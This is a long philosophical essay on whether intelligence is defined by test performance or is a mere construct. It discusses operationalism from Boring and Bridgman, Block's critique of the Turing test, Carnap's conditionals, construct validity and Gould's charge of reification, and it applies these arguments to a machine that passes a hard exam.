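# Is intelligence defined by performance, or is it a made-up construct?

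## What is in dispute when intelligence is defined by performance

Intelligence is the ability, or family of abilities, that people are thought to use when they reason, learn, solve unfamiliar problems and adapt to circumstances. Psychologists have tested for it since the early twentieth century, and philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about whether a machine could have it. No definition has won general acceptance. One proposal defines intelligence by performance, so that any person or machine that does well on suitable tests is intelligent, whatever goes on inside. Critics reply that the testers invented the concept defined this way and that it names nothing in nature. In the encyclopaedia entry *Intelligence*, the philosopher Davide Serpico (2025) ranks intelligence among the most influential and most contested concepts in psychology.

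Suppose a group of examiners writes two hundred problems in logic, reading and planning, keeps them secret, and sets a pass mark of 80 per cent. Everyone concerned agrees beforehand that the exam is hard. A computer system then scores 91 per cent. Anna says the system is therefore intelligent. Ben says the score shows only that the system can solve problems of this sort, which he thinks is no evidence of intelligence. Clara says there is no such thing as intelligence, so Anna and Ben are arguing about a fiction.

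All of them accept the mark. They disagree about what "intelligent" means, whether it refers to anything real, and what a pass is evidence for. These questions are separate, so someone might accept both Anna's definition and Clara's doubt, holding that the system is intelligent because "intelligent" just means "able to pass", and that the word doesn't refer to any inner power.

### Meaning, reality and evidence

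Anna's "therefore" relies on an operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by stating a procedure for measuring or detecting what it applies to. For example, a drink-driving statute might count a driver as "over the limit" when an approved device gives a breath reading above a stated figure. Given that definition, it makes no sense to accept the reading and then ask whether the driver was really over the limit. It still makes sense to ask whether he was drunk, because some people are unsteady below the figure and others seem steady above it.

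Anna's critics say that "intelligent" is more like "drunk" than like "over the limit". Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* makes this point about Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. If "intelligent" means passing the test, the test cannot be wrong. It would then be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. Yet both questions seem sensible. Block describes a repair that still emphasises behaviour by identifying intelligence with a disposition to pass, so that a lucky pass or an unlucky failure can mislead. Anna can accept this repair, but she then has to give up her "therefore", because a single pass would be evidence of intelligence and would no longer settle the matter by definition.

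Clara disputes whether intelligence is real. Psychologists call it a construct, which can sound as if they made it up. A construct is an attribute that nobody observes directly and that researchers postulate to organise or explain what they do observe. For example, people see a colleague stand near the door at parties, speak little and leave early, and they use the word "shyness" for what seems to connect these behaviours. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, list anxiety, self-esteem and motivation as psychological constructs, and they add energy in physics, the chemical bond in chemistry and fitness in biology. Calling intelligence a construct therefore does not by itself support Clara's complaint, since people introduced the concept of energy too, and few conclude that energy does not exist.

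The disagreements Serpico describes give Clara more support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and hardly anyone objects to a number that summarises this tendency. Researchers disagree about what produces it. Some look for a single process in the brain, while others think many processes produce it together, with no one ability behind the scores. Many advocates of testing care more about whether a model is useful than whether it describes the mind accurately. Clara could therefore accept every test result and still deny that there is a single inner power. Serpico partly agrees with her. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, he argues that the idea of general intelligence does not match a natural division of the mind, though he also considers another account of what intelligence is.

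The examiners' direct evidence is that the system solved at least 160 of these problems on one occasion, and anything beyond that is an inference. In *The g Factor* (1998), the psychologist Arthur Jensen shows how soon inference begins with the example of a man who hears seven digits once and repeats them correctly. The man may have a good memory for digits, or the digits may have been his own telephone number. Jensen would not call the feat an ability until the man had met some stated standard of generality, such as succeeding on three out of four consecutive trials with fresh random digits.

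To get from one kind of task to another, testers rely on correlation, the degree to which two measurements go up and down together. Taller people tend to weigh more than shorter people, so height and weight correlate, although plenty of tall people are thin. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (perfect agreement). Jensen works through an example with two test items and a hundred people. Thirty-five people pass both items, 41 fail both, 10 pass only item A and 14 pass only item B. Of the 45 who passed A, then, 78 per cent also passed B; of the 55 who failed A, only 25 per cent did. The coefficient comes from multiplying the two counts that agree, subtracting the product of the two that disagree, and dividing by the square root of the product of the four totals (45 and 55 for item A, 49 and 51 for item B):

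(35 × 41 − 10 × 14) / √(45 × 55 × 49 × 51) = 1295 / 2487 ≈ 0.52

Jensen notes that this is unusually high for two single items. Even so, a tester who knows only that someone passed A would wrongly predict their result on B more than a fifth of the time.

The number also describes a group of people. It can help predict how another person from the same population will do, because that person presumably learned and solves problems in roughly the same way. A machine may have reached its answers quite differently. If so, its pass on A is no basis for predicting its result on B until somebody has tested similar machines on both. Anna needs some reason to think that the human pattern also holds for machines.

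Ben will say that the reason has to come from the mechanism, the internal process by which a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Two children asked for seven times eight might both say fifty-six, even though one has memorised the table and the other adds eight to itself, counting on her fingers. Asking them for seventeen times eight would probably reveal the difference, so Anna can fairly reply that where mechanism matters, a better test will detect it. In his best-known argument, about a machine that only retrieves stored replies, Block disputes that Anna's reply always works.

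### Two senses of "intelligent"

The word "intelligent" has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can compare people who can all think, as when a teacher calls one pupil more intelligent than another. It can also mean able to think at all, which is usually what a philosopher has in mind when asking whether a machine is intelligent. At the start of his discussion, Block says that arguments about Turing's test concern the second use, in which intelligence means something like the possession of thought or reason.

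Course notes from the University of the West Indies, drawing on the philosopher John Kleinig, distinguish the two senses of "intelligent" by their opposites. In the comparative sense the opposite is "unintelligent", and in the other sense it is "non-intelligent". The same distinction applies to colour. A rose is red, a daffodil is some other colour, and a sound wave is not the sort of thing that has a colour. We have separate words for the whole range of colours ("coloured") and one place in it ("red"), but we use "intelligent" in both senses.

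Even if the system's 91 per cent is better than the marks of nineteen in every twenty people who sit the same examination, this does not show that the system is intelligent, as most people are. Ranking people by their marks assumes that all of them can think. Ben disputes that the machine can, and a high place in the ranking cannot settle the question. IQ scores are also comparative. Serpico explains that a modern IQ is a raw score converted to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. It therefore measures how someone did relative to their peers, and it is hard to say who a computer's peers would be.

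Evidence that IQ scores combine skills with no common source would seriously undermine the practice of placing people on a single scale, but it wouldn't show that nobody reasons or that a person is no more intelligent than a stone. Critics of IQ have at most discredited a way of comparing people, though they sometimes write as if they had shown that intelligence doesn't exist.

Jensen draws a similar distinction for a different purpose. He would reserve the word "intelligence" for whatever in the nervous system lets an animal perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. He thinks all biologically normal members of a species have the same intelligence in this sense, and he speaks only of mental abilities when describing differences between people. The proposal makes psychology's terms clearer, but it doesn't help with Anna's machine, because a definition that requires a nervous system rules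 out computers before anyone has tested one. Block's phrase, "thought or reason", leaves open whether a computer could be intelligent.

The comparative sense may not refer to a single quantity, even among people. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, quoted in the UWI notes, asked how much efficiency there is in British Railways. One can compare this year's punctuality with last year's, or the accident rate with Belgium's, but he thought these comparisons do not add up to a total amount of efficiency. He thought the same of a person's intelligence. The UWI notes reply that a general account is still possible despite this variety. A quick marathon takes far longer than a slow 1,000 metres, yet in both cases "quick" means in less time than is normal for that distance. Anyone who wanted an overall score for quickness would have to standardise the times before adding them. This seems to show that "intelligently"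 can have a common meaning, but it leaves open whether the standardised scores would measure one thing.

### The symposia of 1921 and 1986

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* invited leading American psychologists to define intelligence. By Jensen's count, fourteen replied, and their fourteen definitions had little in common. The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who was not a contributor, wrote a few years later, "Chaos itself can go no farther!" Among the contributors, Lewis Terman, who had revised the French Binet scale for American use, defined intelligence as the power to think abstractly. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined it as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Another contributor argued that the so-called general tests measured only the special intelligence that schools reward.

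In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise of asking experts to define intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai report that two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, while Jensen, who contributed to the volume, counts twenty-five experts. The editors compared the new answers with the earlier ones. Jensen quotes their conclusion that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds", and he decided that the search for one was hopeless.

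The tallies probably exaggerate the disagreement, since people can word a definition differently and still mean much the same thing. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, found that contributors in both 1921 and 1986 stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings. Those of 1986 added metacognition, the capacity to understand and control one's own thinking. According to Gignac and Szodorai, 52 professors in the 1990s signed a single definition that listed reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought and learning from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples. In 1921, Thorndike guessed that people sorting behaviour into matters of intellect, character, skill and so on would agree fairly well in about ninety per cent of cases, but would seldom agree if they tried to make the boundaries absolute. Jensen, however, points out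 that the contributors of 1921 differed even over which behaviour counted as a product of intelligence.

Whichever reading is right, a procedure is appealing because psychologists who could not agree on a definition could agree on a score. Jensen puts the reliability of typical IQ tests, meaning the correlation between repeated or equivalent measurements, at about 0.90 to 0.95, so measurement error accounts for only 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in scores. A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Thorndike held that a score's value lies in what it can predict about other intellectual tasks. He expected a twelve-year-old's result to predict book-learning rather accurately, the handling of machines or crops less so, and dealings with people perhaps less still. People can check such predictions without agreeing on what intelligence is. Serpico notes that attempts to measure intelligence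 came before attempts to define it, and Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built their scale for a practical purpose, to find children who needed special schooling.

Defining intelligence by a procedure was also meant to make the argument less heated. For Jensen, a formal definition in science is a convention, neutral between theories, and it makes no sense to dispute one so long as it is clear and useful. He concluded that psychologists should define particular abilities by how people perform on particular tasks and stop using the word "intelligence" for differences between people. Humphreys (1994) preferred to keep everyday words and redefine them for scientific purposes. If psychologists follow Jensen, Anna's examination measures a set of abilities, and her claim that the system is intelligent has no place in the science. If they follow Humphreys, she may use the word, but she cannot assume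 that it still means what Ben means by it.

Recent operational definitions tend to include more than a procedure. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as the best that a person can do, using perceptual and cognitive processes, on a new and standardised task with "veridical scoring", which means that the marker checks answers against widely agreed criteria. Whether a task is new depends on what the test-taker has met before, and the processes happen inside the test-taker. If two candidates gave identical answers but one had practised the questions, only the other would have shown intelligence by this definition. The definition for machines is the same, except that computational algorithms replace perceptual and cognitive processes. Anna would therefore have to find out what the system had trained on before she could claim to be right even by an operational definition.

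In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921) warned his fellow testers against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. He argued that no existing scale could cover every kind of material at every level, so psychologists had to keep looking for standards outside the tests. Two years later, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, which was almost exactly the definition Terman had warned against.

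## Defining intelligence as what the tests test

In 1923 Americans were still arguing about the intelligence tests the army had given recruits during the First World War. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring tried to explain to general readers what such tests show. He starts with what anyone would find by giving one to many people. Some people do much better than others. People who retake the test get similar scores, however hard they try, and the differences between people stay roughly the same on a different test. Adults' scores are fairly steady. Children improve until some point between the ages of ten and twenty, on average about fourteen, but each child keeps about the same rank among the others.

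Boring first concludes from these facts that "intelligence is what the tests test". He means this only as a starting definition of intelligence as a measurable capacity. He admits that the definition is narrow, and he wishes psychologists had chosen a technical term, because the everyday word covers much more. He expects the definition to last only until further observation allows psychologists to extend it.

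Boring would have psychologists extend this definition by correlating test scores with performance at other tasks. If performance at a task correlates with test scores at 60 per cent (now written 0.6), he would say that the task draws about 60 per cent on intelligence and 40 per cent on some special ability. Statisticians would now square the coefficient to find how much of the variation the two measures share, which gives 36 per cent. The method is attractive because psychologists can find out what goes along with intelligence before they agree on what it is.

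Most intelligence tests, including the army's, were batteries of shorter tests, each of which seemed to call for a particular skill such as arithmetic. Boring reports that these short tests correlate with one another less than whole batteries do. He explains that each short test measures both intelligence, which is a "common factor" in all of them, and a special ability. The special abilities are unrelated, so they should cancel out in a total score. No test, then, measures intelligence alone. Boring has gone beyond his own definition, because if intelligence is the common factor, a score on any one test is only an estimate of it.

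Boring uses the narrow definition largely to reassure people. Army psychologists had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and many readers took this for a national disgrace. Boring answers that test scores stop rising in adolescence, much as height does, and nobody worries that the average American is only as tall as a twenty-year-old. Skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had low scores, and Boring accepts both their competence and the test results. He reasons that they had the skill their work required but had probably acquired it later than others did.

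Boring also compares intelligence with power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. Each special ability is like a machine that uses the power for some purpose, and power can be seen only through a machine. He thinks people who work slowly but accurately have no complaint against a timed test, because they are climbing the hill in low gear and their rivals have already moved on. An engine that does 1,000 joules of work in ten seconds has a power of 100 watts, whether it runs on petrol or electricity, and the figure describes its performance without explaining it. But when Boring speaks of a machine using power, he seems to mean something that drives the machine, like the current that turns a motor. Power as a rate of work is enough for Anna, who thinks a system that passes a hard exam is intelligent, but psychologists who look for a single process behind the scores need something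 that drives the performance.

His remarks on animals show his caution. He says that a rat that learns a maze displays some special ability along with the common factor, but that nobody should count the maze as a test of intelligence until correlations connect the two. By the same rule, he would not have accepted Anna's inference until somebody had found such correlations in machines.

The slogan suggests that intelligence is nothing more than test scores. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* comes close to this reading when it describes Boring as equating intelligence with the operations psychologists use to measure it. That description is probably too strong for Boring's 1923 essay, but it fits a doctrine he adopted about ten years later.

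### Bridgman and the Harvard psychologists

The doctrine came from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example is length. To measure a house plot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats this to the far side, counting the rod lengths. She has to correct for the rod's temperature, and for sagging if she holds it upright. According to Bridgman, the concept of length involves only these operations.

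He had practical reasons for caring about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that Bridgman produced pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways of measuring before he could say what pressure he had reached. He was also shaken by Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein asked how anyone would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time. His procedure, which uses light signals, gives different answers to observers in relative motion, whereas physicists had assumed the answer was the same for everyone. Bridgman thought physicists would have seen this possibility long before if they had paid attention to their operations.

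Every way of measuring time compares one process with another, so he concluded that Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly whatever happens in the world, is meaningless. Others would have said that it does not exist. An operationalist would treat the dispute about intelligence the same way. Clara says that there is no inner power behind the scores. The operationalist would reply that her denial is as empty as the claim she rejects, unless somebody can name an operation that would detect the power.

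Psychologists soon tried this move. One of the earliest, H. M. Johnson, used it in 1930 on Fechner's law, a formula from the study of sensation that Verhaegh sets out:

γ = k × log(β / b)

Here β is the size of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a sound, b is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and k is a constant. Each time β doubles, γ goes up by the same amount. Most psychologists took γ to be the intensity of the sensation. Johnson objected that γ is just the number calculated from the other measured quantities. Anyone who claims that γ equals felt intensity must say how to measure felt intensity separately. Otherwise, the claim equates a defined concept with an undefined one. If we replace γ with an IQ score and felt intensity with "real" intelligence, the argument becomes a fairly strong reply to Ben, who accepts the machine's marks but doubts its intelligence.

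Boring taught Bridgman's book in a graduate seminar in 1934. One of the students was Stanley Smith Stevens, who published two papers the next year demanding that psychologists define every concept by public, repeatable operations. Stevens promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions", and Verhaegh found in the archives that the line came from Boring's comments on the drafts. Stevens held that every operation ultimately consists of telling things apart. As his fellow student Douglas McGregor put it, an object is ten centimetres long when an observer cannot detect a difference between it and ten centimetres of the scale. Both men worked on sensation, and neither paper was about intelligence tests.

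The doctrine didn't bring the agreement that Stevens hoped for. B. F. Skinner, who had also learned from Bridgman, defined a reflex as an observed correlation between stimulus and response. He dismissed Stevens's programme as a relic of nineteenth-century psychology. Verhaegh concludes that the Harvard psychologists mostly used operationalism to justify what they were already doing and to attack their rivals. Bridgman called Stevens's version "just plain twisted". He had warned in 1927 that concepts are too hazy for a clean-cut logical analysis, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is highly doubtful that he meant to offer a precise theory of meaning. The objections below therefore apply to the doctrine that psychologists made from his book, and only partly to Bridgman.

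### Objections to the doctrine

L. J. Russell raised an obvious difficulty in 1928, and *Operationism again* still treats it as decisive. If a concept is nothing but an operation, then length measured by ruler, by triangulation and by radar are three concepts, as independent as length and weight. By the same reasoning, every intelligence test defines its own intelligence. Two psychologists who use different tests cannot disagree about how intelligent a child is, because they are talking about different things, and a new edition of a test defines a different concept from the old one.

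Bridgman accepted this consequence for length. He said each set of operations should, strictly, have its own name, and that saying a star is so many light years away means something different in kind from saying a goalpost is 100 metres away. In practice he let physicists keep one name where two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, for everything that both can measure. Intelligence tests don't quite meet this condition. Suppose two IQ tests correlate at 0.8, which would be a good result. People who score 130 on one will average 124 on the other, and about a third of them will be more than nine points away from that average.

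An operationalist could relax the condition and accept rough agreement. But since by his account the tests measure different things, he would still have to treat the agreement as a coincidence, or at least as an unexplained fact. Boring's common factor offers an explanation, though it might be wrong. A strict operationalist can't propose it until someone finds a separate operation for detecting the factor.

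A related worry, which Block raises about Turing's test, is that a test that defines intelligence cannot give the wrong answer about it. If a girl takes an IQ test with a high fever and scores 85, then scores 115 a month later, her teacher will say that the first result was wrong. An operationalist may answer that the procedure includes the conditions for carrying it out, just as Bridgman's includes the temperature of the rod, so the girl with a fever never really took the test. This is reasonable, but testers still need a way to decide which conditions to include. They exclude fever because they think it hides what a child can do, but they don't exclude a poor vocabulary, which also lowers scores. It's hard to see how they could make that distinction without some idea of what the test is supposed to measure.

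The same problem arises when we compare generations. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that average IQ scores have risen by between 5 and 25 points per generation, but that many scholars don't believe intelligence itself has risen that much. They may be mistaken, but if intelligence is simply the test score, their doubt makes no sense and researchers would have no reason to look into it.

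If each test defines its own concept, there also seems to be no reason to prefer one test to another. Chen imagines someone who defines intelligence by how fast a person runs 100 metres. This test would be simple, exact and reliable, so on this view it seems no worse than an IQ test.

Chen's answer draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Carnap held that there is no clear-cut right replacement, so we should ask whether a replacement is satisfactory. A satisfactory one is exact, covers most of the cases the old word covered, helps to formulate many general laws, and, other things being equal, is simple. For example, people used to call anything that lives in the sea a fish, but zoologists adopted a concept that excludes whales because they could say far more about the remaining animals. Running speed fails as a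 definition of intelligence because it has little to do with what people meant by the word. Carnap also mentions psychologists who described a test exactly, looked for laws connecting its results with other quantities, found none and dropped the concept.

An operationalist can accept all of this and consistently reply that scientists choose concepts for their usefulness and that none is truer than another. But he cannot say that a new test measures intelligence more accurately than an old one, as test designers routinely do. He also has to check usefulness again for each new kind of test-taker. Chen thinks IQ scores have been very fruitful for people but doubts that they are for machines, partly because researchers have built systems just to solve IQ problems, and these may do well on the test and badly at everything else.

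### Carnap's conditional

Carnap is also the source of a more technical repair, which he published in *Testability and Meaning* in 1936 and 1937. It starts from a puzzle about people and things that nobody has tested. An obvious way to define intelligence by an examination is:

x is intelligent if and only if: if x sits the examination, x passes.

In the logic that Carnap was using, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second false. No stone has ever sat the examination. The inner statement is therefore true of every stone, and all stones are intelligent. Requiring that x actually sits the examination and passes has the opposite result, since everyone who died before the examiners wrote it turns out not to have been intelligent. Carnap moved the condition to the front:

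If x sits the examination, then x is intelligent if and only if x passes.

This conditional does not classify stones or the dead as either intelligent or unintelligent. It also leaves infants and people who cannot read unclassified, and Chen worries that the IQ definition shuts them out. Psychologists can add a second conditional for a different test that infants can take. One concept can then have many tests, which answers Russell's objection.

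Adding conditionals, though, turns what was supposed to fix the meaning of a word into a prediction about people, and the prediction is usually false. If a pass on test A shows that someone is intelligent and a failure on test B shows that she isn't, nobody who takes both can pass A and fail B. In Jensen's example of two test items and a hundred people, 24 people passed one item and failed the other. Psychologists could weaken the conditionals to say that someone who passes is probably intelligent. The test could then be wrong about someone who takes it, which Carnap's original form rules out. But a pass would be only evidence of intelligence, as it is under Block's repair.

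### Later definitions by performance

Some psychologists have continued to defend Boring, including van der Maas and colleagues in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). Others have looked for a definition that still concerns performance but is broader than any one test. Humphreys (1994), in *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, defines intelligence as the size of the repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge that a person has acquired by a particular time. He calls it a phenotypic trait, meaning an observable characteristic, whatever mix of genes and upbringing produced it.

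A test can only sample such a repertoire, much as a vocabulary test of forty words samples the thousands that someone knows. This deals with the objections. Different tests can sample the same repertoire, an unlucky sample can give the wrong result, and a test that covers more of the repertoire is better than one that covers less. Someone still has to decide which skills are intellectual. Humphreys leaves this to the consensus of researchers in the field, which he thinks avoids circularity. Flynn (1994) called the definition circular all the same, but it's perhaps fairer to say that Humphreys has moved the difficulty. The definition isn't strictly circular, because anyone can check what researchers agree on. But one still has to identify the researchers, and if they change their minds, people become more or less intelligent without learning or forgetting anything.

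Other critics thought Humphreys had left out the most important thing. Jensen (1994), in *Humphreys's "Behavioral Repertoire" an Epiphenomenon of g*, accepted Humphreys's facts but treated the repertoire as a by-product of g, the general factor that statistical analysis extracts from the correlations between tests. Carroll (1994) suspected that intelligence is some state of the person that shows in more or less intelligent behaviour, and thought psychologists could measure it without knowing precisely what it is. Humphreys (1994), in *An Unrepentant Author*, observed that most of his commentators wanted "something deeper, more basic, more causal".

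Suppose two twelve-year-olds know and can do exactly the same things, but one of them has missed three years of school. Most people would guess that she is more intelligent. By Humphreys's definition, the two are equally intelligent. He could add that if she does learn faster, her repertoire will soon be larger and the tests will show it. His critics would want to know why it will be larger. He could investigate that too, but he wouldn't call the answer "intelligence".

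Artificial intelligence researchers had a further reason to define intelligence by performance, which was to compare systems that work in very different ways. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a working definition in *What is Intelligence?*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He starts from Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He calls this "optimization power" and likes that it refers to measurable results, however the agent gets them, whether by consciousness or by brute calculation. He says people usually want to know whether a machine will perform well enough to replace human workers or to improve itself. He adds that consciousness may matter as well, but that we already have a separate word for it.

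Muehlhauser then adds that if two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that uses far fewer resources seems to act more intelligently. He suggests defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". This makes the definition depend partly on how an agent works. If two chess programs played identical moves, one on a phone and the other on a warehouse full of computers, the one on the phone would be more intelligent, but an observer who saw only the moves could not tell them apart. The definition also depends on what an agent wants, and someone who loses every game to a small child may want to lose. Muehlhauser admits that the definition is imprecise but thinks it's good enough to begin with, pointing out that engineers made plenty of progress on self-driving cars before anyone had defined one precisely.

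Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence abstractly as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive processes. Nobody could build a test from that alone, so they pair it with the operational definition in terms of new, standardised tasks and objective marking. Having both lets psychologists check a test against the abstract definition and reject it if it doesn't fit.

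They use memory for digits as an example. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised for some 250 hours and reached 68 and 82, and one reached 106 after another 350 hours. If digit span were part of the definition of intelligence, as it is part of many IQ tests, this practice would have made the students exceptionally intelligent. But this kind of training hardly improves anything else, and other researchers found that people who practised with digits did no better with letters. Gignac and Szodorai would say that the students had acquired expertise, and that the task stopped measuring their intelligence once it was no longer new to them. In 2024 they made the same judgement about most AI systems, because developers often train them on material from the tests.

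However, novelty is harder to establish than a score. Even an examiner who knows every problem a candidate has seen before must decide how similar an earlier problem has to be to count as practice. For example, it's not obvious whether tomorrow's sudoku is novel for someone who has solved a thousand others.

### Using a definition and believing the doctrine

Verhaegh notes that psychology textbooks still teach students to define their variables operationally, although few psychologists now believe that such definitions capture a concept's full meaning. The two positions are consistent. Suppose a researcher counts a rat as hungry if it has gone 22 hours without food. Her colleagues know exactly what she did and can repeat it. If three of the rats then refuse food, she may well decide that they were ill and not hungry, and look for a better criterion. If she believed that "hungry" meant only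 22 hours without food, she would have to report that three hungry rats didn't want to eat, and she would have no reason to change her criterion.

Boring seems to have written his essay from the researcher's position. He proposed a rule for using the word "intelligence" while psychologists gathered more evidence, and he expected the evidence to change the rule. Anna can likewise state that in her report "intelligent" will mean "scored at least 80 per cent on this examination". This is fine if she says so clearly, but it doesn't answer Ben, who was using the word in its old sense.

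## What people mean when they call intelligence a made-up construct

Many people agree with Clara that there is no such thing as intelligence, but they mean different things by it. Some mean only that intelligence is a theoretical term for something nobody can observe directly. Others mean that testers have mistaken a number for a thing in the head, or that somebody with particular values chose which abilities would count. Others compare general intelligence to theories that scientists have abandoned, or say that people have many abilities but no general one. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

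### A theoretical term

Tough-minded American psychologists of the 1940s used "hypothetical" almost as an insult. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that psychologists were confusing two kinds of concept. An intervening variable summarises a relation between things that people can observe. To use a hypothetical construct is also to claim that some unobserved thing or process exists. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable, while the electron is a hypothetical construct. To say that a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms is to say that 20 volts will drive 2 amperes through it, that 30 volts will drive 3, and so on. A physicist who accepted every meter reading would have to accept that the wire has that resistance, but could still doubt that electrons exist.

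Their main example from psychology is Clark Hull's formula for "habit strength", which he used to predict how strongly a trained animal will respond:

H = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of rewards the animal has had, w is the size of the reward, t is the delay before it arrives, and t′ is the time between the signal and the response. The number e is about 2.718, and the other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl call the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement". If i is 0.1, cumulative reinforcement is 0.63 after ten rewards and 0.86 after twenty. They argue that asking whether it really exists can only mean asking whether responses strengthen with reward in the way the formula says. The terms could also be grouped differently, and they count fifteen equivalent sets of variables, so it would be odd to ask which set the rat really has.

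If Hull adds that habit strength is a change in the animal's nerves, he gives the term "surplus meaning". The formula could then fit perfectly and his theory still be false. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* connects the tradition of treating such entities as useful fictions with Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that a theory of inner events should be true, not just useful, and that its entities should exist in the same ordinary sense as Singapore does.

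Intelligence can be a concept of either kind. Boring's starting definition, that intelligence is what the tests test, makes it an intervening variable. If it were a single brain process behind the scores, it would be a hypothetical construct. If Anna uses "intelligent" only to summarise performance, she can readily admit that people made the term up, because people make up every summary and the only question is whether it's convenient. And no discovery about the system's inner workings can refute her. But the word then loses most of its power to explain. Saying that the system passed because it is intelligent is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. We learn that the glass would probably have broken under other knocks too, but not what about the glass made it break.

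*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out a method for psychologists who want more than a summary and need to tell a good construct from a bad one. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A tester who claims only that correlation has nothing to interpret, but if he claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. The tester then looks for more evidence and finds that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety fits these results better than ambition does.

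Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct with observations and with other constructs. They hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and that at least some of the laws must concern things people can observe. They imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities correlate with one another, but the other three parts, which include reaction time and judging the middle of a line, have almost nothing in common with them. He decides that intelligence is skill with words. He then finds that people who score badly also misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments, which supports his view. But a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, also draws heavily on the factor that the four correlated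 parts share, so he has to rethink the concept even though he invented it.

Psychologists can continue to rely on a construct even when it conflicts with the kind of evidence that first supported it. Binet's scale won acceptance partly because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments. But in 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

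Revising a construct after a failed prediction could be legitimate progress or a way of protecting the test from criticism. A psychologist can blame the failure on the test, the theory or the experiment, so a determined one can save almost any construct for a while. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require fresh data after every revision, and say that nobody can maintain a claim about a test after repeated negative results. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed their advice and that nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. It is fair to call a construct "made up" if its supporters cannot name a result that would count against it.

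But passing this test wouldn't prove Clara wrong. Cronbach and Meehl allow constructs that are close to pure description as well as ones that posit hidden processes, so intelligence could be a legitimate construct in psychology even if it is only a summary.

### A number mistaken for a thing

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused testers of forgetting that they had only a summary. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he attacked the idea that one can assign worth to people and groups "by measuring intelligence as a single quantity". He thought this idea depended on two fallacies. One is reification, "our tendency to convert abstract concepts into entities", which he thought psychologists had done with IQ and g. The other is ranking, the habit of arranging complicated variation on a single ascending scale.

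The decathlon shows how reification goes wrong. Officials convert an athlete's results in ten events into points and add them up. The total is real, and it determines who wins medals. But if a commentator says that an athlete jumped far because of her high total, he has the cause backwards, since the jump helped make the total high. She may also have a trait that helps her in most of the events, such as powerful legs. To show that, he would have to examine her legs, because he can't infer it from the total alone.

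Gould's charge of reification is therefore true of anyone who calculates a general score and then, with no further evidence, treats it as the cause of the results it was calculated from. Independent evidence of a cause would answer the charge. Gould also argued that the statistics behind g cannot supply that evidence, but the charge doesn't depend on that argument.

Some descriptions of reification are too broad to identify a mistake. Warne (2020), in *IQ Does Not Correspond to Brain Anatomy or Functioning*, describes it as treating an abstract idea as if it were real. By that description, it would be a mistake to treat inflation as real, even though it reduces what people's savings can buy. Jensen (1982), in a hostile review, read Gould's book as an account of how testers made judging people's worth by a single number look scientific. If Gould is right, that is a good reason to check the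 testers' work, but people with bad motives can still discover a real cause.

I find MacCorquodale and Meehl more helpful here, because they show where the error comes in.

 

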